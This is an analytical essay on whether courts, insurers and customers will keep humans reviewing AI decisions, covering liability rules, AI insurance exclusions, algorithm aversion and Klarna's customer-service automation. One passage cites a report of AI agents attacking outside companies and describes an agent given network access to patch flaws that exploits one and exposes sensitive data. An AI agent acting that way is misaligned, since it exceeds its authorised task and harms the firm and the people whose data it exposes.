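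Making the expert liable can be the best rule only if it leads the expert to check the AI. If the AI is so poor that nobody uses it, or so good that checking isn't worthwhile, the rule achieves nothing that developer liability wouldn't, and it removes the developer's reason to improve the AI. De Chiara and colleagues therefore expect the best rule to change as AI gets better, with operators liable at first and developers later.

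One numerical example in the paper sets V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. With these values, the model's formulas imply that a liable expert checks favourable advice as long as the AI's advice is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Developer liability becomes the better rule once the basic technology is right about 83% of the time. Between 83% and 95%, it is better even though it gives up a human check that is still worth having, because the improvement in the AI is worth more. This counts against the reply, since a legal system that aimed only to reduce total losses might stop encouraging human review before the review became useless.

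The exact percentages come from invented numbers and mean little for any real profession. The general result also depends on customers being unable to observe the system's accuracy. If they could, they would pay more for a better system, and making the expert liable would produce both careful checking and the right investment. Public testing of AI systems would therefore strengthen the case for holding operators liable. The model also assumes that both parties can pay in full. Because it always includes a human expert, it can't show whether liability would stop a firm from replacing the expert altogether.

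Its third rule, which excuses experts who have checked, can lead an expert to check only to make the developer pay for any harm. This happens over some range of accuracy, when the expert cares little about reputation and a court can see that a check took place but not what it found. The expert then pays for the check and chooses the risky option whatever it reveals, so the check prevents no harm.

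### A signature instead of a safeguard

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely control does harm. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Htin's main example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was inattentive, but Uber had assigned a person to passively watch a system that usually worked, which people do badly. Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use predictive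 software. They are blamed for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

Using an employee as a crumple zone may spare managers from prosecution or bad publicity, but the employer usually still has to pay the victim because of vicarious liability. Companies benefit more financially when the human supervisor is not their employee. Tesla's supervisor was a customer, and an AI vendor's is often a doctor or clerk employed by the buyer. Tschider argues that such people can shield companies from liability, because defendants have long blamed human error and a human in the loop gives them more opportunities to do so.

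Whether a lender pays for real oversight or just a signature depends on what courts accept. Suppose courts excuse the lender in three quarters of cases when a reviewer's name is on the file, whether or not the reviewer read the application. A signature costs $0.50 and catches no errors, so the lender still bears a quarter of the $40 expected loss, for a total of $10.50. A real review costs $7.96 and catches 60% of the errors, but the lender's total is $11.96, so the signature is cheaper. If courts excused the lender in only half of cases, the real review would be cheaper, with a total of $15.96 compared with $20.50 for the signature.

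Courts can therefore encourage real oversight by examining how well it works. Htin proposes treating a firm as negligent if it gives someone a supervisory role without the design, training and information the role requires. Htin also wants courts to distinguish meaningful oversight from "warm body" roles, in which the person has no influence. The share of deliberately planted errors that the person catches would be strong evidence of which kind of role it is. But a low catch rate would also be evidence against the firm, so its lawyers may prefer that it never run the test.

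### When keeping the human is the careless choice

Hand's formula can also count against people. In the 1932 case of the tugboat T. J. Hooper, Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have brought them weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts can then require more than its usual practice.

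The same reasoning could apply to an AI that outperforms people. The law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that ordinary malpractice law would eventually push doctors to defer to diagnostic systems that outperformed them. They feared that doctors would defer too much and proposed changing the law to keep them meaningfully involved. If they are right, a human stays because the law requires it, and the requirement is needed partly because the cost of lawsuits encourages doctors to defer to the AI.

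Overriding a good AI may be riskier for a firm than never having bought it. Suppose each correct decision the lender's reviewer overturns does as much harm as an AI error. The reviewer then does more harm than good once the AI errs on fewer than about 1.6% of applications, even before counting the reviewer's salary. A lender that still gave this reviewer the final decision could hardly call that a precaution. Fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made this kind of mistake when they overruled an AI that was confident and right.

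Records make the problem worse. When a reviewer wrongly overrides the AI, the file shows the correct recommendation and who rejected it. A reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation can at least say that the system advised it. Reviewers who understand this have a reason to agree with the AI even when they have doubts, and would then catch fewer of the errors they were employed to catch.

The *Benavides* claims support the same conclusion. Of the three features the plaintiffs wanted, only the camera would have made the driver a better supervisor. Automatic braking would have acted without the driver, and the limit on where Autopilot worked would have removed the driver's choice of where to use it. Under Florida law, a product is judged by the state of the art when it was made, so leaving such features out becomes harder to defend as they become common. The features courts come to expect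 may well be ones that leave less to human judgement.

This change will probably be slow, because courts still give considerable weight to what others in a trade do. While most lenders employ reviewers, a lender that removes them will need its lawyers to explain why it did less than its competitors if something goes wrong. Custom therefore protects human review for a time, including some review that costs more than it saves. But competition can also change the custom. If a few lenders remove their reviewers without obvious disaster, others can cite them as evidence that doing so is reasonable, and each lender that follows reduces the legal risk for the next.

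## What insurers exclude, price and require

Firms rarely expect to pay large damages themselves because they buy liability insurance, so their insurers have a strong interest in how carefully the firms make decisions. An insurer could keep people involved in those decisions by refusing to cover unsupervised AI, charging more to cover it, or making human review a condition of cover.

Insurance can also weaken a lender's reason to keep a human reviewer. Suppose the lender insures itself against every loss its AI's errors cause, and the insurer adds a quarter to the expected loss for its own costs and profit. Without a reviewer, the expected loss is $40 per application, so the premium is $50. With a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors, the expected loss is $16 and the premium is $20. The reviewer costs $7.96 per application and cuts the premium by $30, so the lender keeps the reviewer. But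 if the insurer can't tell which lenders have reviewers and charges them all the same, a lender can save $7.96 by dismissing its reviewer and pay nothing extra for the additional errors, which economists call moral hazard. As more lenders do this, the insurer has to raise the premium towards $50, even for lenders that still pay for reviews.

Insurance therefore helps the reply only if insurers know which firms check their AI's decisions and give those firms better terms.

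### The Verisk exclusions

Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid claims that involved it like any others. The industry calls this "silent AI". The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms that remove this cover from general liability policies, which businesses buy mainly against claims that they injured someone or damaged property. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) published the full wording of the forms.

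| Form | Part of the policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, meaning goods already sold and jobs already finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

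All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. None has an exception for output that a person has checked. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, says that courts usually take "arising out of" to require only some causal connection, though they interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even if the project's staff reviewed and approved the drawing.

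Human review therefore probably doesn't restore cover, so these forms are a poor way to keep people in decisions. An engineer who checks every line of an AI-assisted drawing loses the same cover as a firm that sends the drawing out unread. The engineer could get that cover back by giving up the AI.

The forms may also not exclude some AI systems that act alone. In *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, distinguishes generative AI from "regular" AI that processes data and makes decisions. On that reading, an AI that inspects car brakes unsupervised could stay covered while the engineer's checked drawing would not. A court might decide otherwise, since the forms' definition of generative AI includes "responses" as well as content.

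Many harmful decisions cause only financial loss, which general liability policies don't usually cover anyway. For example, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, but caused no injury or property damage. Such claims belong under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. The insurer W.R. Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for these policies that covers almost any use of AI, and it offers a similar one for policies that protect company directors.

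*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to a Lloyd's of London forum, reproduces an absolute exclusion in full. The exclusion removes cover for claims over a chatbot's promises and over a firm's inadequate AI procedures or training, so a firm sued for supervising its AI badly would not be covered. Crawford warns that exclusions this broad could apply even when someone fails to proofread a reply suggested by an email program and sends it with a costly typo.

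An exclusion can still encourage checking, because an uninsured firm bears the loss itself. The lender's reviewer would again prevent $24 of losses for $7.96, but the lender has this incentive only if it can pay for its losses. An uninsured lender with $5 million of capital is judgment-proof for most of a $20 million loss, meaning it could not pay what a court could award. If the lender had enough cover, its insurer would pay the victims and would have a reason to require more care beforehand.

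### How far insurers have adopted them

Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that by April 2026 Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents. The title overstates the evidence, which consists of filings with state regulators rather than policies. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

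These figures are a poor measure of how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states can appear in the records 40 times, and it may never attach the form to a policy. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* compares a filed form to a "back-pocket tool" that insurers apply case by case. It also cites an analysis by the data firm Insuraviews, which found that seven insurers made more than 60% of the AI exclusion filings. About 40% of the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm's main policy has reached its limit.

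Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance and stood to gain from wide adoption, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately.

Insurers also face some pressure against broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Carrier Management, expects exclusions to spread quickly but thinks some insurers will hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns its money by finding cover for clients, so it has an interest in opposing such exclusions,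 but Doyle also pointed out that there had been very few claims so far.

Cyber insurers have mostly continued to cover losses involving AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, found that most were clarifying their policy wording rather than adding exclusions, even after several AI developers disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies. QBE, for example, said its cyber policies still cover losses from conventional cyber incidents that AI leads to.

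This is only a partial counterexample to the exclusions, because cyber policies usually pay after a security incident or data breach. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a chatbot that invents a fact may cause a loss without either. The Reuters report describes a harder case, in which a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws and the agent exploits one of them instead, exposing sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the agent's access is authorised at the start. Some insurers may decide that cyber insurance doesn't cover a costly decision by an agent working as designed. If they do, the firm will bear the loss unless another policy covers it. But if a firm's cyber insurer keeps covering its AI on the old terms, the insurer gives it no new reason to keep a human reviewer.

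### Why the risk is hard to price

Insurers would ideally charge each firm for its own risk, but they have few past AI claims from which to estimate it. An insurer that has covered 300 firms for a year without an AI claim still can't rule out a 1% annual chance of a claim at each firm. At $1 million per claim, each firm's expected loss could be as high as $10,000 a year.

An insurer needs far more data to work out how much a reviewer is worth, and until it has that data, any discount for human review is a guess. Suppose review cuts a firm's chance of a claim from 1% a year to 0.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the insurer would need to observe about 3,000 firms with reviewers and 3,000 without for a year. A large insurer could eventually collect this much data, but by then many of its clients would be using a different model.

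The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, had no market data on AI claims, so in 2025 it ran a survey asking for opinions. Nearly all of the 144 responses came from underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price. Many respondents found the questions difficult, partly because insurers often didn't know whether a client used AI at all. Without that information, an insurer can't charge a client more for using AI unsupervised.

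Most of the underwriters weren't very worried either. They rated clients' existing precautions inadequate in only 18% of responses. On the risk that AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice, 89% called the precautions adequate, although 58% thought such a loss might reach the full policy limit. At most 19 people answered the questions on that risk, all before the agent incidents of 2026. Still, an underwriter who thinks clients are already careful enough has little reason to require a human reviewer.

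Correlated failures are a more basic problem than missing data. Insurance works because most clients have no loss in a given year, so their premiums pay for the few who do. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is below 0.2%. But if every firm uses the same AI model and all their losses come from the same flaw, each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected loss is the same, but an insurer that collected $12.5 million a year would need 80 years of premiums to cover the $1 billion.

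One firm can also produce many claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices, so the firm faces thousands of identical claims instead of one. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* says that AI systems are hard to explain, which can make a claim more expensive to defend even when the firm did nothing wrong.

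It may be unclear whether repeated errors count as one claim or many, which can matter more than the size of the loss. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, discuss this in their summary of a separate Lloyd's Market Association report on professional insurance. Suppose an accounting firm's AI makes the same mistake for 500 clients, who each lose $10,000, for a total of $5 million. The firm's policy pays up to $1 million per claim, after the firm pays the first $25,000 of each. If the mistake counts as one claim, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm bears $4 million. If it counts as 500 claims, each is below $25,000 and the insurer pays nothing.

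In both cases the firm keeps most of the loss despite being insured, as premise 3 requires, but this depends on the policy's terms. If the firm had to pay only the first $1,000 of each claim, 500 separate claims would cost the insurer $4.5 million, unless the policy also capped the insurer's total payments for the year.

Some signs suggest that insurers charge for AI risk anyway. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, says some insurers are reportedly raising premiums or asking more questions. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect firms that control their AI well to get better prices. Neither source gives a figure, so it is unclear whether the discount for having a human reviewer comes close to the reviewer's salary.

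### Specialist AI policies

A few companies sell insurance for AI failures. Claims Journal names Armilla, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL, which cover risks such as false output, intellectual property infringement, and models that perform worse than expected. Armilla worked with Lloyd's of London on a warranty for chatbot errors, according to GARP, a professional association for risk managers.

Insurance against AI underperformance could develop without human reviewers. Suppose a vendor promises that its model will read 98% of invoices correctly, and a policy pays if the rate drops to 95%. The insurer can test the model on sample invoices and set a price without knowing whether anyone checks the results in daily use. Making the model more accurate would then lower the premium, but hiring a reviewer would not. This counts against premise 5, because the insurer would have an incentive to favour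 better AI over human oversight.

Testudo's policy is closer to ordinary liability insurance. As described before its launch, it covers claims by outsiders for financial loss caused by errors or misstatements in AI output, and for defamation, infringement, injury, property damage and leaked data. It is meant for companies that use another firm's generative AI, for example in a customer service chatbot, not for the developers. An airline could presumably use it to insure against a case like Moffatt's. Testudo also promised to avoid invasive, time-consuming audits, so it is less likely to find out how well anyone supervised the chatbot.

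Fenwick says specialist policies are at an early stage and not yet widely adopted, and Trades Coverage found no state-regulated standalone policy that restores the cover building contractors lose under the new exclusions. But insurers are evidently willing to cover some AI that acts alone. For example, Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, has a malpractice policy. If more insurers offer such cover at a reasonable price, refusals to insure will no longer be much of an obstacle to full automation.

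### Human review as a condition

There is little public evidence that insurers make human approval a condition of cover. Most of what exists is advice on what insurers should ask. Hopkins suggests asking applicants, "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?" The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, proposes asking whether a person always reviews important decisions. For law firms, it suggests asking whether people review all AI-generated legal work before it reaches a court or client.

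Francis-Pike and colleagues report that some insurers have begun sending questionnaires about staff training, acceptable uses of AI and human-in-the-loop procedures. An insurer may be able to refuse a claim if the firm gave a false answer when it applied. A firm that promised to review everything and then stopped without telling its insurer would be taking a risk even if its policy didn't mention review.

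Two arguments suggest that professional insurance can come close to requiring human review. Crawford warns that even if a policy has no AI exclusion, an insurer may argue that a professional who passed on AI output without any supervision did not provide a "professional service" and so isn't covered. Francis-Pike and colleagues, describing the Lloyd's Market Association's report, write that an underwriter may cover a person's failure to notice an AI model's error but won't cover a fault in the firm's own systems. An accountant who fails to notice that the AI invented a tax rule might therefore be covered, while a firm whose software sent the same advice straight to the client might not be.

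This is probably the best support that insurance gives the reply, but it rewards having a person who can be at fault, whether or not that person catches many errors. An accountant who skims the AI's work has also failed to notice the error. An insurer that pays for such failures should want to know how often they happen, but the suggested questions cover who checks the work and how qualified they are, not what share of deliberately planted errors they find. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed a defect were usually still confident in the code, so a firm could answer the questions honestly even if its reviewers missed many errors.

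Insurers could write a stricter condition. Chubb advises firms buying fraud cover to ask which controls the insurer expects, such as calling back to confirm a payment or having two people approve it, and whether these will be warranties, which are promises the firm can lose its cover for breaking. Requiring two people to approve a large payment adds fairly little work because such payments are rare, but requiring a person to approve every chatbot answer would remove most of the reason for having the chatbot.

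Competition makes it harder for insurers to impose strict conditions, because an insurer that requires a human reviewer may lose clients to one that doesn't. Insurers face competitive pressure like that on the firms they cover. They may also accept a cheaper safeguard than human review. The Insuraviews presenters predict that some AI exclusions will include exceptions for disclosed and auditable uses of AI. A firm could meet that standard by keeping good automatic records, without having a person approve decisions.

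### Lemonade's discount for Tesla drivers

One car insurer charges less when AI does more of the driving. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reported in January that Lemonade would cut its per-mile rates by about 50% while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was engaged, starting in Arizona and then in Oregon. Lemonade said the lower rates reflected "what the data shows to be significantly reduced risk".

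Lemonade's discount counts against the idea that insurers will always charge more when software takes control. But despite its name, the software requires a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over, so it keeps a human on the loop. The discount reflects the difference between a person driving and a person supervising, and doesn't show what Lemonade would charge if nobody supervised.

Lemonade's discount doesn't show how much claims would cost if the software drove unsupervised. Suppose claims cost 6 cents per mile when a person drives and 3 cents when a person supervises the software. If the supervisor never prevents a crash, claims would still cost 3 cents per mile without one. If the supervisor prevents 85% of the crashes that the software would otherwise cause, claims would cost 20 cents per mile without one, more than three times as much as for an ordinary driver. Waymo's insurance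 claims are better evidence, since its cars have no driver.

Even the comparison with ordinary driving is uncertain. People may turn the software on mainly where driving is easy, in which case those miles would have been safer anyway. Lemonade may also have set the price partly to attract Tesla owners. Its policy insures the driver, who may share the blame for a crash with Tesla, as in the *Benavides* case. The manufacturer's insurer would have to price a different risk if there were no driver.

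What the discount does do is pay people to stop driving and start supervising.

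## Customers' distrust of automated decisions

Customers can make automation expensive by taking their business elsewhere, even if courts and insurers do nothing. In principle, this could give a company a reason to keep a human reviewer who no longer catches enough errors to justify the cost. For example, once the lender's AI errs on only 0.5% of applications, the lender gains $1.99 per application by removing the reviewer. But if the lender loses $400 in profit for each applicant who leaves, that gain disappears once about one applicant in 200 leaves because no person makes the decision.

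Impatience has the opposite effect. If waiting for a reviewer drives away one applicant in 25, the lender loses eight times as many customers by keeping the reviewer as by removing the reviewer. The lender therefore needs to know what customers do when the machine is quicker or cheaper, which a survey about trust in AI doesn't measure. It also needs to know whether customers object to an AI deciding on their loan, which would require a person to be involved in the decision, or only to having nobody to complain to, in which case a staffed phone line may be enough.

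### Trust before and after an error

Psychologists call a preference for human judgement over a more accurate algorithm "algorithm aversion". Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. Some began by watching a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and some did neither. The first three groups saw the correct answer after each prediction. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's for ten more students would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the correct answer.

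The model beat the participants in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and almost twice as large when they ranked American states by airline passengers. But in all four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it. Of the people who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it make predictions, though in one study this difference could have been due to chance. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human.

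Depending on the study, people who bet on the human gave up between 22% and 40% of the average bonus that the model would have earned them. But the amounts were all under a dollar, and people who had watched the model were about equally confident in both forecasters, so they probably didn't realise they were giving up money. The model's failures in the first study were also easy to see, because its forecasts came within five percentiles of the true value only about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for the participants. People would have much less reason to abandon a system that is right 99% of the time.

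Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In experiments on estimating song popularity, romantic attraction and numbers from an image, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

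The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. In the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't seen the model at work were more confident in it than in the human. In the first study, they rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of five and in themselves at 2.70. Among people who had watched the model, confidence in it was only 2.49. People seem to start with some trust in algorithms and lose it quickly when they see mistakes. If so, customers' distrust depends on how many errors they see, which may be far fewer than the AI makes.

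Both sets of experiments also suggest that people resist algorithms most when the alternative is their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves, though this compares results from separate studies. A bank's customers usually choose between the bank's AI and its employee, so the best-known experiments probably exaggerate how strongly customers would object. Employees whose judgement an AI would replace, such as the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied, may resist more stubbornly.

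### Control without a human decision-maker

A firm may be able to overcome much of this aversion by letting people modify an algorithm's forecasts, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three later studies in which participants who could adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts were considerably more likely to use it than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and earned more as a result.

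This weakens the case that distrust will keep employees in decisions. A lender could give applicants some control without involving a loan officer, by letting them correct their recorded income, choose between two repayment plans or ask the AI to reconsider. But the experiments involved forecasts rather than loans, so these options might not satisfy applicants whom the AI has refused, who have little use for a choice of repayment plans.

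Customers also differ widely in whether they prefer a human or an algorithm. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 paper with preliminary findings, reports that people divided about equally when asked to choose between the two in a range of settings. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite earlier research in which people preferred human fund managers to algorithms for investments with moral undertones. People may not mind software calculating an exchange rate but still want a person to decide whether to repossess their home.

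An even split would leave room for both kinds of firm, at least if human decisions cost customers nothing extra. But by the lender's figures, a human decision costs about $8 more per application and takes longer. A customer who prefers a person at the same price may accept the AI to save $8. The lender could test this by offering both at different prices, which would be more useful than another survey of attitudes.

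### What users and the public say

*What 81,000 people want from AI* is an Anthropic survey of 80,508 users of its model, Claude, in 159 countries. In December 2025 a version of Claude interviewed them about their hopes and fears, and Claude then sorted the answers into categories. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%, which includes AI making decisions without oversight and companies forcing people to use AI. Respondents mentioned 2.3 worries on average.

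When the researchers counted everyone who discussed the matter anywhere in their interview, 37% said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, while 22% said AI helped them decide. Of those who mentioned unreliability as a problem, 79% had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of all lawyers had experienced it, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions.

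All these people were still using Claude. Like the participants in the 2015 experiments, they had seen an AI make mistakes, and many kept using it anyway. The survey can't show how many others gave up, because Anthropic interviewed only active users. It also asked about their hopes before their worries. Still, the survey is a clear example of people complaining about AI without deciding to stop using it.

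Its respondents were also mostly using AI as a tool. A lawyer who doubts a citation from Claude can look it up, but someone whose bank has refused them a loan usually can't check whether the AI was right. People may therefore be less tolerant of errors in decisions that a company makes about its customers than of errors in a tool they use themselves.

The wider public has different worries. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. The second most common fear overall was dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the interviews, which used open questions. But the difference in worries matters, because a customer who avoids a firm's AI out of concern for its workers won't change their mind when the AI becomes more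 accurate. Such customers could in theory restrain automation for much longer than those who fear mistakes. However, few people know how many staff their bank employs, and fewer would pay more to support them.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, is a well-known example of a firm that replaced service staff with AI and later reconsidered. In a February 2024 press release, Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and resolved requests in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. It also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries and expected $40 million in extra profit that year.

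In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the cost-cutting had gone too far. He told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and that customers needed to know that "there will be always a human if you want", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, with flexible hours like those of Uber drivers.

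This retreat was much smaller than it sounds. The pilot had two agents. Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna employed through outside contractors, so the plan was mainly to swap one group of people for another. Klarna still expected its own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year as people left. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first".

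Klarna later told the newsletter Big Technology that the assistant was doing the work of another 100 agents and could now explain to customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services, which it couldn't do at launch. CXM (2025) reported that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. In February 2026 CX Foundation (2026) described Klarna's plan for two tiers of service, with AI for basic requests and people for a "VIP" experience. Klarna was recruiting some of those people from its own customers. According to Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski still planned to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long term.

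Klarna says customers rate the assistant as highly as human agents, but that comparison may overstate how well the AI performs. If the assistant answers the easy questions and passes the hard ones to people, equal scores could mean that people would have done better on the same questions. Siemiatkowski's remark about lower quality suggests that the average score didn't reflect some problems with quality.

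If the $60 million is an annual saving, losing roughly 4.2 million customers, or 3.5% of Klarna's total, would cancel it. This estimate uses Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), which give average revenue of $33.70 per active customer. About 43% of that, or roughly $14.40, remained after the costs of processing payments, funding loans and covering bad debts. Klarna gained 9 million customers in the year to June 2026, bringing its total to 120 million.

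Klarna's growth doesn't prove that nobody left over the service, since the company was also launching new cards and signing up hundreds of thousands of shops. It might have grown faster with better support. But any loss was evidently small enough for the company to absorb. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 12% and the net loss shrank, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) reported that purchases rose 24% in the United States and 7% elsewhere. On 17 November, Klarna gave a small group of users another AI assistant, meant to help with shopping, bookings and returns (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*, 2026). Klarna therefore belongs among the firms that automated service and kept most of the savings, even though people often cite it as a failure.

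Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely, but on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts, arguing that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs, and let the staff keep them.

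Neither Commonwealth Bank nor Klarna has shown that customers left because they distrusted AI. By the union's account, Commonwealth Bank's bot hadn't taken over enough of the work, a problem that a better bot would solve. The bank also faced a union with the means to contest its figures. Klarna responded to what it thought customers wanted by offering them human agents to talk to. These new agents don't approve the AI's answers before customers see them.

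Letting applicants speak to a person on request costs a lender much less than having a person review every application. If one applicant in 20 asks, and each conversation costs $6, the cost is $0.30 per application, compared with $6 if every application is reviewed. Customers who want to appeal to a person can do so, and if that person can overturn the AI's decision, some wrongly refused applicants also benefit. But applicants who never call get no protection, and neither does the lender when its AI approves a loan it should have refused, because the borrower has no reason to complain.

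### Customers who can't see or can't leave

Customers can punish a firm for automating a decision only if they know it is automated. The public argument about Klarna and AI has mostly concerned its chatbot, which customers can see, rather than its decisions to let people pay later, which happen in a moment at the checkout. Klarna assesses every transaction individually, and its margin after transaction costs is about 1.2% of the value of purchases. On a purchase of $124, the average balance its customers owe, the margin is about $1.50, so a $6 human review would cost four times what Klarna earns.

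Firms can therefore respond to distrust by putting people where customers will notice them, even if those people do little to improve decisions. As a result, distrust may preserve human contact more than human judgement. A friendly employee who reads out an AI's refusal may calm an applicant without having any power to change the decision. A reviewer who corrects errors in a back office wins no customers unless the firm advertises the reviews, and outsiders can't easily check whether the advertisement is true.

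Many of the people affected by automated decisions aren't customers. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday over its hiring software, had no business to withdraw, because employers buy the software and he was a job applicant. Someone claiming a state benefit can't take the claim to another government. Borrowers with poor credit may find only one lender willing to lend to them. People in these situations who distrust the AI can't make the firm or agency lose money by leaving, so they have to rely on complaints, lawsuits or votes.

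Even customers who have a choice can lose it as lenders compete. The first lender to automate may lose its most distrustful applicants to rivals that still employ loan officers. If those rivals then automate to match its prices, the applicants can no longer find a human loan officer elsewhere, and no lender loses much business to their distrust. A few lenders might survive by charging more for human decisions, as Klarna's talk of "VIP" service suggests, but then only customers who could afford the higher price would get them.

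The effect of familiarity on distrust is harder to predict. More contact with an AI gives customers more chances to see it fail, which the 2015 experiments suggest would reduce their trust. But as the AI improves, fewer customers see it fail, so fewer have reason from their own experience to distrust it. A customer who contacts a company four times a year has a 34% chance of meeting at least one error if the AI gets 10% of requests wrong, but only a 4% chance if it gets 1% wrong.

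News coverage can offset this, since millions of people who have never ridden in a robotaxi may see coverage of a single crash. It also affects firms unevenly. A bank that misjudges 1% of loans may never make the news, while a company whose one failure is filmed can lose customers it had served well.

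## Self-driving firms after they removed the driver

Several companies have tried to run cars without a driver on public roads, where crashes are visible to the public and victims can sue. If removing the human is as expensive as claimed in the reply, the expense should be visible at these companies.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four of these companies. They describe Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, as cautious and open, with the best safety results. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Tesla was also aggressive, and critics often accused it of using its customers as beta testers. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. Commercial success followed much the same order. When the essay appeared in April 2025, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was shutting down and Uber had sold its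 unit, while Tesla's outcome was still uncertain.

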